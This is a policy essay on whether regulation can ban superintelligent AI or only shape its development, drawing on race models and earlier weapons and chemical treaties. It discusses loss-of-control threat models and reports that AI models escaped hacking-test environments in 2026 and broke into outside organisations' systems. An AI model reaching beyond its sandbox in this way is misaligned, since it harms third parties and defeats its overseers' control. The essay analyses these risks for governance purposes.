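# Can regulation prevent superintelligent or malignant AI, or only govern how AI is developed?

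## Two kinds of rule: forbidding a system and governing how it is made

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it, and scientists, legislators and the heads of some of those companies disagree about what the law can do. Some want a ban, a rule intended to stop anyone from creating a certain kind of AI system. Others want development rules, which let companies build advanced AI but govern how they do it, through testing, security, reporting, inspection, approval or limits on pace. A single draft law can contain both, but it is useful to distinguish them because they fail in different ways.

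### Superintelligent AI and malignant AI

Most people in the debate mean roughly the same thing by superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" and includes a draft treaty for a worldwide halt. Legal texts define the word differently, and those differences determine which systems a law covers.

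Neither phrase gives an inspector much to measure, and a ban that applies only once superintelligence exists comes too late to prevent it. Drafters therefore turn to precursors, the inputs or capabilities leading to superintelligence that a law can restrict beforehand. Scher and colleagues would stop progress short of artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI at human level in every cognitive domain, because a system that could do AI research by itself might reach superintelligence very quickly.

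Malignant AI is AI that does grave harm. An AI system can be malignant or superintelligent without being both. The harm can occur because people built or used the system to cause it, or because the system's goals conflict with people's, which researchers call misalignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It lists cyberattacks and help with biological weapons under "malicious use", and loss of control under "malfunctions". Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

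A law has good reason to treat misuse and misalignment differently. When a person misuses a model, the law can deter and punish that person, and the developer can refuse their requests or close their account. Punishment does not deter a misaligned model, and the harm can start before any customer has used the product. Models have broken into outside systems without a malicious user asking them to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, during a test of their hacking skills, had escaped the test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's details suggest the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a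 testing partner, not because they deliberately escaped.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar practical distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that misuse depends on the safeguards a developer installs and how it tests them. Loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can inspect the model's inner workings, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. So much of a law against misuse can apply at release and afterwards, while a law against misalignment has to regulate what happens inside the company.

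The stakes may differ too. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even an unprecedented catastrophe from misuse, but would get no second chance if AI permanently disempowered people. Someone who accepts this could consistently want a ban on superintelligence and settle for development rules against misuse. Scher and colleagues point out that their proposed halt would also keep stronger tools from criminals. It would do little, though, to stop criminals from using models already in circulation.

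### How a frontier model is made, and where a law could act

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. Developers train these models rather than programming their behaviour line by line. In training, they set up a layered network of simple processing units, feed it very large amounts of text, images and other data, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections between units whenever the output is wrong. These connection strengths, called weights, are the numbers that make up the finished model.

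There are hundreds of billions to trillions of these weights, and Scher and colleagues stress that no one can adjust them by hand to give a model a particular goal. The simplest rule a legislator might want is that a model must have no dangerous goals, but no inspector can confirm this by reading the weights. The rule has to rely on things people can observe, such as the inputs, the developer's procedures or the model's behavior in tests.

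Chips are the most tangible of the inputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. A single chip doing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, so developers run thousands of specialised chips at once. This is part of why building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A state can control who buys such chips, register where they are, cap the compute in one training run or require a licence for runs above a certain size.

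Capability can keep rising under a cap on compute alone, because better algorithms extract more capability from the same compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research, which is harder to police than chips because ideas have no physical location.

After initial training, developers refine the model for particular tasks, a stage called post-training. Running the finished model is called inference. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at inference, which a model can use to work through intermediate steps before it answers. A law that counts only the operations in initial training will leave out some of what makes a model capable.

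Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it, so a thief with enough chips can do nearly as much with it as the developer can. Some developers publish their weights. Bengio and colleagues note that this helps research and groups with little money, but also that nobody can recall the weights afterwards and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. A law can require security against theft and set conditions on publication, but it has to do so before the weights are stolen or published.

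Developers usually run a model inside the company before the public sees it, and may never release it at all. This internal deployment matters because the models write code and run experiments for the next model. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors with less and less human work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also takes this prospect seriously. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records a warning of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI approaches systems that could build themselves without human control. A law that takes effect only when a company sells or publishes a model would miss this internal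 work. To govern self-improvement, a law needs to cover internal use and give outsiders some way to see it.

Release to the public is the last of these points. A law can require tests and approval before release, and safeguards, monitoring and incident reports after it.

A law that applies early in this chain covers few suppliers and takes effect before anything dangerous exists, but it is blunt, because the same chips have many harmless uses. Applying the law later allows it to respond to what a particular model does, but by then the model exists and may have been copied. A ban on superintelligence almost has to apply early, while development rules can apply at any point in the chain.

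### Preventing, delaying and shaping

A ban succeeds if no system of the forbidden kind exists anywhere for the time the ban specifies. This worldwide standard is demanding, but it seems right for superintelligence, since people who fear losing control of such a system have little reason to care which country it started in. Development rules have an easier standard to meet, because they succeed if they lower the chance of harm from the systems that companies build.

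A law might prevent superintelligence, delay it, or shape it, and people on all sides confuse these effects. A law prevents superintelligence if it stops everyone in the world from building it during the period the law covers. It delays superintelligence if it makes the first one arrive months or years later. It shapes superintelligence if it lowers the chance that the system does grave harm once it exists, whether or not the arrival date changes. One measure can have more than one of these effects. For example, a compulsory test that takes two months both shapes and delays. A delay lowers the chance of grave harm if people use the time to make the systems safer, but it could raise that chance if it holds up only the careful builders.

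Partial coverage weakens a ban much more than it weakens a development rule. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a system has a 10% chance of causing harm if built, and that there is an 80% chance that the first builder will be a company within the law's reach. Suppose also that a development rule halves the risk from the companies it covers and does not change who builds the system first. The overall chance of harm then falls to 6% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10%), so the rule partly succeeds. A ban with the same reach stops the companies it covers, but somebody else builds the system later, so the ban delays the system but fails to prevent it.

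Scher and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might hold for a couple of years, until the next closest developer caught up. They add that it is unclear how far the frontier was from superintelligence to begin with. These figures therefore measure the lead that the pausing side gives up, and T could move by more or less than that.

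The effect of a proposed law or treaty depends on whom it binds and for how long, so its label is a poor guide. A permanent ban that binds one country may amount to a short delay. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose has "prevent" in its title but aims to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. If every country complied, it would prevent superintelligence for as long as it lasted.

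People disagree about whether delay is worthwhile. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down does nothing to reduce the threat of extinction and that only such a ban would. Amodei favours pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but makes sense now, when an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

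Miotti's claim looks too strong. Scher and colleagues also want a worldwide halt, but their case depends on people solving the safety problems in the meantime, so they too think that time has value. The disagreement is over how much time those problems need. Pacing could lower p a good deal if a year or two is enough, but it would mostly change the date if the work takes decades.

### Who wants what

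The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released on October 22, 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and a broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable. In a newsletter on the release, the institute reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

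The Statement calls for prevention, with no end date, until two conditions are met. It covers development, so a company could not avoid the prohibition by keeping a system in-house. But it is a declaration, not a draft law, and its stated purpose is to make widely known how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. A legislator who wanted to enact it would have to settle questions it leaves open, including who would judge whether a consensus exists, how to measure public buy-in, and who would enforce the prohibition until then. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads it narrowly, as a claim that under anything like present conditions, nobody should be allowed to take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence.

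In September 2026, legislators in two countries proposed bans on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban it in the United States and pause the most advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, but the bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In the United Kingdom, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a ban that ControlAI had drafted, but the government will not support it, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

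The company leaders who have spoken up for regulation mostly want development rules. In November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation on testing, inspection and pace instead. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed the general idea of pacing in September (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). Amodei, at least, came to this position recently. In January, he had dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that authoritarian countries would keep going and no one could make them stop.

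Amodei calls stopping both undesirable and infeasible, and the two claims need separate answers. Whether it is undesirable is a judgement about what people would lose, which reasonable people can weigh differently. His claim that it is infeasible is a prediction about what rivals would do, and its accuracy depends a good deal on what a ban controls and who enforces it.

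## Testing the argument that a ban only changes who builds it

The prediction that rivals would defeat any ban is older than today's AI companies. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, after which progress would run beyond human control. He accepted that such intelligence might prove impossible. If it was possible, he thought it would arrive even if every government understood and feared the threat, because forbidding advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

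### Vinge's two conclusions

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Technology can produce intelligence greater than any human's.
2. Every advance towards it gives whoever makes the advance an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
3. The advantage is so attractive that if some people stop, others will carry on, whatever governments forbid.
4. So a ban changes who builds superintelligence first, but does not prevent it.
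5. The people who start the process have some choice over the conditions in which it starts, and some conditions are less dangerous than others.
6. So people can influence how superintelligence turns out, even though they cannot stop it.

The last step of the argument is the case for development rules. Vinge called this the "freedom to establish initial conditions" and compared it to setting off an avalanche, where a small push has large effects. He admitted that nobody may know which push is right.

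The argument against a ban has a gap between steps 3 and 4. Vinge shows that somebody will still want to build superintelligence, but that person may lack the means. He needs the further premise that no ban can keep the means from everyone who has the motive. Most supporters of a ban dispute this premise, arguing that a ban can restrict access to the chips.

The argument that competition would defeat a ban also counts against development rules. Vinge rejected the idea of building rules into the mind of a superhuman machine because he thought that rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. Similarly, if testing and inspection slow a company down, a rival that skips them will overtake it. Someone who uses competition to dismiss a ban therefore has to explain why it wouldn't also undermine the rules they prefer. The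 best explanation is probably that a two-month delay for testing gives a rival much less of an opening than a ban does. But then a law's futility depends on how much it slows the people who obey it, which is a weaker claim than Vinge's.

### How later writers changed the argument

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, shared many of Vinge's fears. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, in Wired (2000), covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He called for "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He acknowledged that an arms race would be very hard to end once it began, and that inspectors would struggle because the dangerous work looks so much like ordinary commercial work. But he pointed out that nobody was working under threat from an enemy at war, as the scientists who built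 the first atomic bomb had been. Habit, money and the competitive need to know were driving the work, and he thought people could still change course.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that they could not. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that the developments Joy feared were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he added that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide, and that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground, where the less responsible practitioners would have the expertise. By 2003, in Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century*, he was describing a race to develop legal standards and defensive technologies in time.

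Vinge had said that a ban hands the lead to someone else. Kurzweil's point about work going underground strengthens that argument. He added that whoever takes the lead is likely to be worse, so a failed ban does more harm than no ban. How far this applies to AI depends on how easily people can hide the work. A few programmers can work in secret, but a project that needs thousands of specialised chips and the electricity to run them is harder to hide.

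John McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, assumed in *Accelerating AI* that AI research would be easy to hide. He argued that if the United States alone gave up AI, it would only increase the incentive for rogue states to develop it. He thought a worldwide agreement would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and worse ones, because a bomb requires a large industrial plant and can be built in only a few ways, whereas there are many routes to strong AI and researchers can work on it "in a garage". He also dismissed Joy's suggestion that scientists adopt something like a Hippocratic oath, arguing that many would refuse to swear it, governments would not let their own scientists keep it, and even a willing scientist could not tell which discoveries would eventually advance AI.

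McGinnis thought people could influence what kind of AI arrived first. He wanted the government to fund "friendly" AI, meaning AI that will not endanger humans, with panels of scientists choosing the projects. If friendly systems kept a head start, they might help guard against the others. He preferred grants to rules because he thought officials did not know enough to write clear requirements. A reader can therefore accept every step of Vinge's argument and still reject development rules, because subsidies are another way to set the starting conditions.

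A few years later the garage had become a dorm room. Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), thought McGinnis had overstated the resources that AI work needs, because anyone with a reasonably modern computer could now contribute to open-source projects. Scherer listed four features that make AI research hard to regulate in advance:

- It is discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure.
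- It is diffuse, because people working on one component may live in different countries.
- It is discrete, because people can design separate components at different times without coordinating.
- It is opaque, because outsiders may be unable to see how the finished system works.

Scherer expected companies to move their work offshore if the rules at home became too intrusive, and cited Vinge to explain why. This concern applies to development rules as well as bans. Scherer still saw good reason to think that law could reduce the risks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* proposes to do this indirectly through differential tort liability, which exposes some developers to heavier claims for damage than others.

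The premise that someone could build advanced AI in a garage no longer fits the frontier, where a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch, but it may still fit later builders. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, points out in the 2023 article *Can regulation stop artificial intelligence wiping out humanity?* that the power of today's supercomputers will eventually be available in a laptop. A state could also wait for a competitor to find a promising method and then copy it, or smuggle a finished system across a border on a hard drive. The first builder needs resources that a government can see, but later builders need fewer of them each year, so a ban that works at first can fail later unless governments keep tightening it.

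Most current versions of the argument are more guarded than Vinge's. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, writes that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore, but also cites human cloning and biological weapons as cases where red lines exist. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* still makes the blunter argument, calling the Statement on Superintelligence a futile attempt to halt technological progress.

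### What "inevitable" leaves open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea most carefully in his technological completion conjecture, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts quotes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

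The conjecture is consistent with superintelligence arriving in 2030 or in 2300, and with people developing the means of controlling it long before or long after that. A treaty that postponed superintelligence for eighty years would not contradict it. Anyone who cites the conjecture against a ban therefore needs separate evidence that the delay would be short.

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which aims to change the order in which technologies arrive. It means delaying harmful technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. The proposal falls between Vinge's two conclusions because it uses restraint, as a ban does, but succeeds if the protection arrives first, even if the dangerous technology arrives later.

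### A worked example of the race

A simple game can test Vinge's premise about competition. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to build superintelligence. The state that builds it first gains 10, and the other loses 10. With probability p, the system causes a catastrophe in which both states lose 100, whichever state built it.

Suppose B abstains. If A builds, it gains 10 with probability 1 − p and loses 100 with probability p. A's expected gain is positive only when 10(1 − p) is greater than 100p, which means p is below 10/110, or about 9%.

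Now suppose that B builds. If A abstains, it faces the same catastrophe and also loses 10 if the system works. If A builds too, each state has an even chance of being first, so the gains and losses from the contest cancel and only the risk remains. These are A's expected payoffs, assuming that a second builder does not change p:

| Choices | A's payoff | If p = 5% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
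| Both abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A builds, B abstains | 10(1 − p) − 100p | 4.5 | −12 |
| A abstains, B builds | −10(1 − p) − 100p | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both build | −100p | −5 | −20 |

At 5%, A does better by building whether or not B builds, and the same is true for B. So both build and get −5, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge describes. Promises to abstain do little here, and a ban works only if it changes the payoffs. A penalty above 4.5 would deter A if it expected B to abstain, but the penalty would have to exceed 9.5 if A expected B to build.

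When p is 20%, A does best by matching B. If B abstains, A gets 0 by abstaining and −12 by building. If B builds, A gets −20 by building and −28 by abstaining. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both states abstaining is now stable, but so is both building, because neither state gains by switching alone. A should abstain if it thinks the chance of B building is below 1.1 − 0.1/p. That limit is 10% when p is 10%, 60% when p is 20% and 90% when p is 50%. A treaty between states that think the danger is moderate therefore needs very good inspection, but it could survive a lot of suspicion if they think the danger is high.

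The futility argument can also be self-fulfilling, because telling governments that nobody can stop the race changes what they expect their rivals to do. When p is 20%, a government has a reason to build if it believes its rivals certainly will, and a reason to hold back if it believes they probably won't.

The 9% threshold depends on invented payoffs. If catastrophe cost 1,000, the threshold would fall to about 1%, and if a leader considered catastrophe no worse than losing the race, it would rise to 50%. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. That range includes the 9% threshold, so under the original payoffs, well-informed governments could honestly disagree about which game they are in.

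That disagreement is itself dangerous, because the more optimistic state's estimate determines what both states do. If A thinks p is 20% and B thinks it is 5%, B builds regardless of what A does, and A builds too because it knows this.

Vinge wrote that every advance in automation brings an advantage, which supports one more good reply. A state may never face a single decision to build superintelligence. Suppose that it instead faces ten smaller steps, each with a 3% risk of catastrophe and the payoffs above. Each risk is below the 9% threshold, so both states take every step, and by the end they have run a 26% risk (1 − 0.97^10) for no lasting advantage over each other. A ban on only the last step would not stop this process. To interrupt it, the law has to prohibit an earlier step, while that step still looks fairly safe and the temptation to take it is strongest.

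### What racing does to safety

The game above treats p as fixed, but a builder in a hurry may take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's enmity, e, measures how much it minds another team's success. At e = 0 it does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

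When none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), where e is enmity, or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because capability then matters more than recklessness in deciding who wins.

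If two teams know each other's capability, again with μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as an information hazard, a case where people would be safer not knowing. This is a problem for laws that require companies to publish what their models can do, although a company could report to a regulator in confidence.

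This model can test the claim that whoever obeys a rule is simply overtaken, but it cannot show whether a ban would work, because no team has the option of staying out. Suppose a law forces one of two teams to take full precautions (s = 1) and leaves the other free, with μ and e still at 1 and capabilities still unknown. The free team now wins with probability 1 − s²/2, so it maximises s(1 − s²/2) by choosing an s of about 0.82, and wins two races out of three. But the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, because a team racing against a careful opponent has less need to be reckless. Even if the free team ignored its opponent's precautions and kept its safety at 0.5, the risk would fall to about 44%.

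In this model, the law does change who is likely to build first, as Vinge said it would, but it still makes the world much safer. The result relies on the generous assumptions that full precautions remove all the danger and that both teams judge the risks correctly. If nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, forcing a team to take every known precaution would achieve much less.

Grace reached a similar result with a different model, in which two players divide their effort between safety and capability. In one example, the opponent puts all its effort into capability, so a player that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of winning. The player should still choose safety if half the benefit of its safety work reaches the opponent. The example starts from only a 7% chance that unaligned AI causes doom, a risk at which most people would expect racing to make sense. Grace calls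 these models flawed and claims only that they are better than the intuitions that support racing.

### Is the race a fact or a choice?

Grace replies more broadly that claims about what technology will inevitably do are predictions about what people will choose. People leave many valuable technologies undeveloped or develop them slowly, often out of caution. Even without opposition, a strong incentive does not guarantee quick results. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, when infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, yet nobody seriously tried to make a drug from the mould until 1939. Grace also criticises the habit of treating any force above zero as unlimited, which leads people to dismiss a regulation as worthless if it misses one dangerous project.

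This is persuasive against the word "inevitable", but less so against the prediction itself. Unlike penicillin, AI might give one state power over the others. Technologies that governments deliberately restrained are better evidence, though their record is mixed. Grace also guessed in 2022 that persuading the ten most relevant heads of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, and admitted to having little evidence for it. In September 2026, several of those people endorsed the idea of pacing, which suggests that persuading them was less hopeless than many assumed, but does not yet show that they will slow down.

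Another reply is that delay is worth having even if prevention fails. A year's delay gives researchers more time to work on safety and gives governments and public opinion time to change. With the payoffs above, a delay that cut p from 20% to 15% would be worth 5 to each state when both build, or half the value of winning the race.

Critics answer that the time gained by a delay may be short or badly spent. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as writing that if the leading companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. On this view, restraint by the leaders only postpones the disaster unless progress in hardware and software stops everywhere. Grace also lists reasons an early delay might be wasted. Safety research may be more productive when researchers have advanced systems to study, in which case a country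 with a limited lead should save its slowdown for later. And if the money available for hardware keeps growing during a pause, progress may catch up quickly afterwards. These objections concern when and how widely to slow down, and they don't show that delay has no value. They count much more against a pause by one country than against a worldwide halt that also covers chips.

Yudkowsky now supports such a halt. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, also of the institute, argue that a state that understood the danger would have no reason to rush ahead, since its own leaders would die too. They note that North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them. They say people who expect a country to cheat are picturing leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth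 and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They accept that some state might take that bet, but think the real odds are far worse.

The worked example supports the logic of their argument. Their 5% falls in the range where building is the better choice whatever the rival does, and near-certain death falls well inside the range where abstaining is stable. The example also shows that Vinge went too far, because if every government were in deadly fear of superintelligence, and each knew that the others were, none would have a reason to build it.

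But their argument depends on governments sharing that fear, and many well-informed people do not. The heads of several leading companies have said publicly that AI could be catastrophic and have gone on building it, which suggests that they put the odds much lower than Yudkowsky and Soares do, or think that someone else would build it anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a coalition of powerful states that did believe in the danger could monitor unconvinced governments and threaten them, in the last resort with military force. In terms of the game, the coalition would impose the penalty that makes building a losing choice for an optimist. This could work with only some governments persuaded, but they would have to include the strongest ones, because it is hard to see who could impose the penalty on the United States or China.

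### The view that superintelligence is the wrong target

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that superintelligence is a real prospect. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while remaining tools. They reject both Vinge's determinism and the drastic measures his opponents want.

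"AI as Normal Technology" bases its case on the difference between inventing a method and putting it to use. It expects AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations change slowly and safety-critical fields are cautious for good reason. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The paper also cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

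If they are right, a ban would give up benefits to prevent something that was not going to happen. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would in that case make things much worse. They expect the harms from AI itself to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong.

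Slow adoption is a weaker safeguard than it looks. A developer can use its own model to build the next one as soon as the model works, without the convincing a hospital would need before trusting it. Recursive self-improvement needs only one early adopter, and the frontier developers already use their models this way. The models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 were far from superintelligent, but their escape also counts against the claim that keeping control requires no technical breakthroughs.

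Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to it. Someone could accept it as the most likely future and still see a 10% chance of something much worse, which is enough to matter when the loss is large. Resilience would help in many of those worse futures, particularly against misuse, because a society can patch its software and treat the sick. It would help much less against a permanent loss of control, because recovery depends on people still being in charge.

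## What earlier bans on technologies achieved

Vinge claimed that forbidding an advance only ensures that someone else makes it. Decades of government bans on weapons, chemicals and medical procedures provide evidence for checking this claim. Several of these bans have held back things that powerful states or companies wanted. But hardly any has prevented every violation, and a single violation might be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

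### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. In a later answer he raised the possible number to 25, according to Gard's *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (2012). More than sixty years later, there are nine. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that they held a total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

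The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a bargain between its members, took effect in 1970. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) lists its aims: to stop the spread of the ability to make nuclear weapons, to guarantee every member the right to civil nuclear energy, and to have the five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 take steps towards phasing out their arsenals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects members' facilities but cannot punish violations itself. It reports them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

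Kennedy's numbers don't reliably show what would have happened without the treaty, because he was warning about the consequences of failed diplomacy and the treaty was not the only restraint. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *Differential Technology Development* that control was possible because the materials were difficult to get, but that it has depended more on political pressure than on legal restrictions. Still, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, according to Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that no state can resist a decisive weapon.

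India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, left and built a bomb. Iran stayed in but ran a secret nuclear programme. An Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed it in 2002. Sanctions led to a deal in 2015 that limited the programme, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran then gradually stopped complying.

In September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency estimates that before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Iran has not accounted for this stock or let inspectors back into the bombed sites. The Security Council will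 probably do little, because Russia and China can veto any action. In October, Iran was still deciding whether to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). Inspectors can therefore establish a breach years before anyone manages to end it, and bombing can leave them unable to check what remains.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has remained in force even though four countries beyond the five it recognises as nuclear powers have nuclear weapons. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts argues in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) that the risks of most past technologies grew with the number of units built, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a ban on superintelligence would have to be more effective than nuclear controls have been.

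In another respect, a ban on superintelligence would be easier to enforce than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop states from copying a weapon that everyone knows is possible. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because a copier can use existing designs and knows the thing is worth having. The ban would lose this advantage once somebody built the first superintelligence.

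### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. Members share information voluntarily and are supposed to settle suspicions by consulting one another. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a large weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues note that the convention failed to detect the programme, which became known only when defectors exposed it.

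Unlike the ban on biological weapons, the treaty against chemical weapons has inspectors, who also oversee the destruction of stockpiles. Syria used chemical weapons anyway and lost some of its rights under the treaty. But Sandberg considers the enforcement fairly effective and thinks these weapons could be far more widespread than they are. He also credits the strong taboo against biological weapons with slowing their spread. A taboo can have some effect without inspections, but this one did not stop a superpower that thought it could break the ban in secret.

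The United States rejected one proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because inspectors might have seen companies' proprietary information. AI developers could raise the same objection, probably more strongly.

How closely AI resembles biology depends on which part of AI a law restricts. A large training run is more like enriching uranium, while research on better algorithms is more like biology, because a small group can do it and it looks like ordinary work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty for a worldwide halt, describes verifying its research ban as one of the plan's weak points. If inspectors cannot check compliance with that ban, states that obey it will have to guess whether their rivals do too.

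### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these bans. It requires countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the substances the protocol controls.

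Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes for the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol, so they lost a product but kept their customers. The protocol also restricts members' trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join risked losing both suppliers and buyers. Poorer countries received money and extra time to switch.

Scientists can detect breaches of the ban on CFCs by measuring the atmosphere, without entering factories. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

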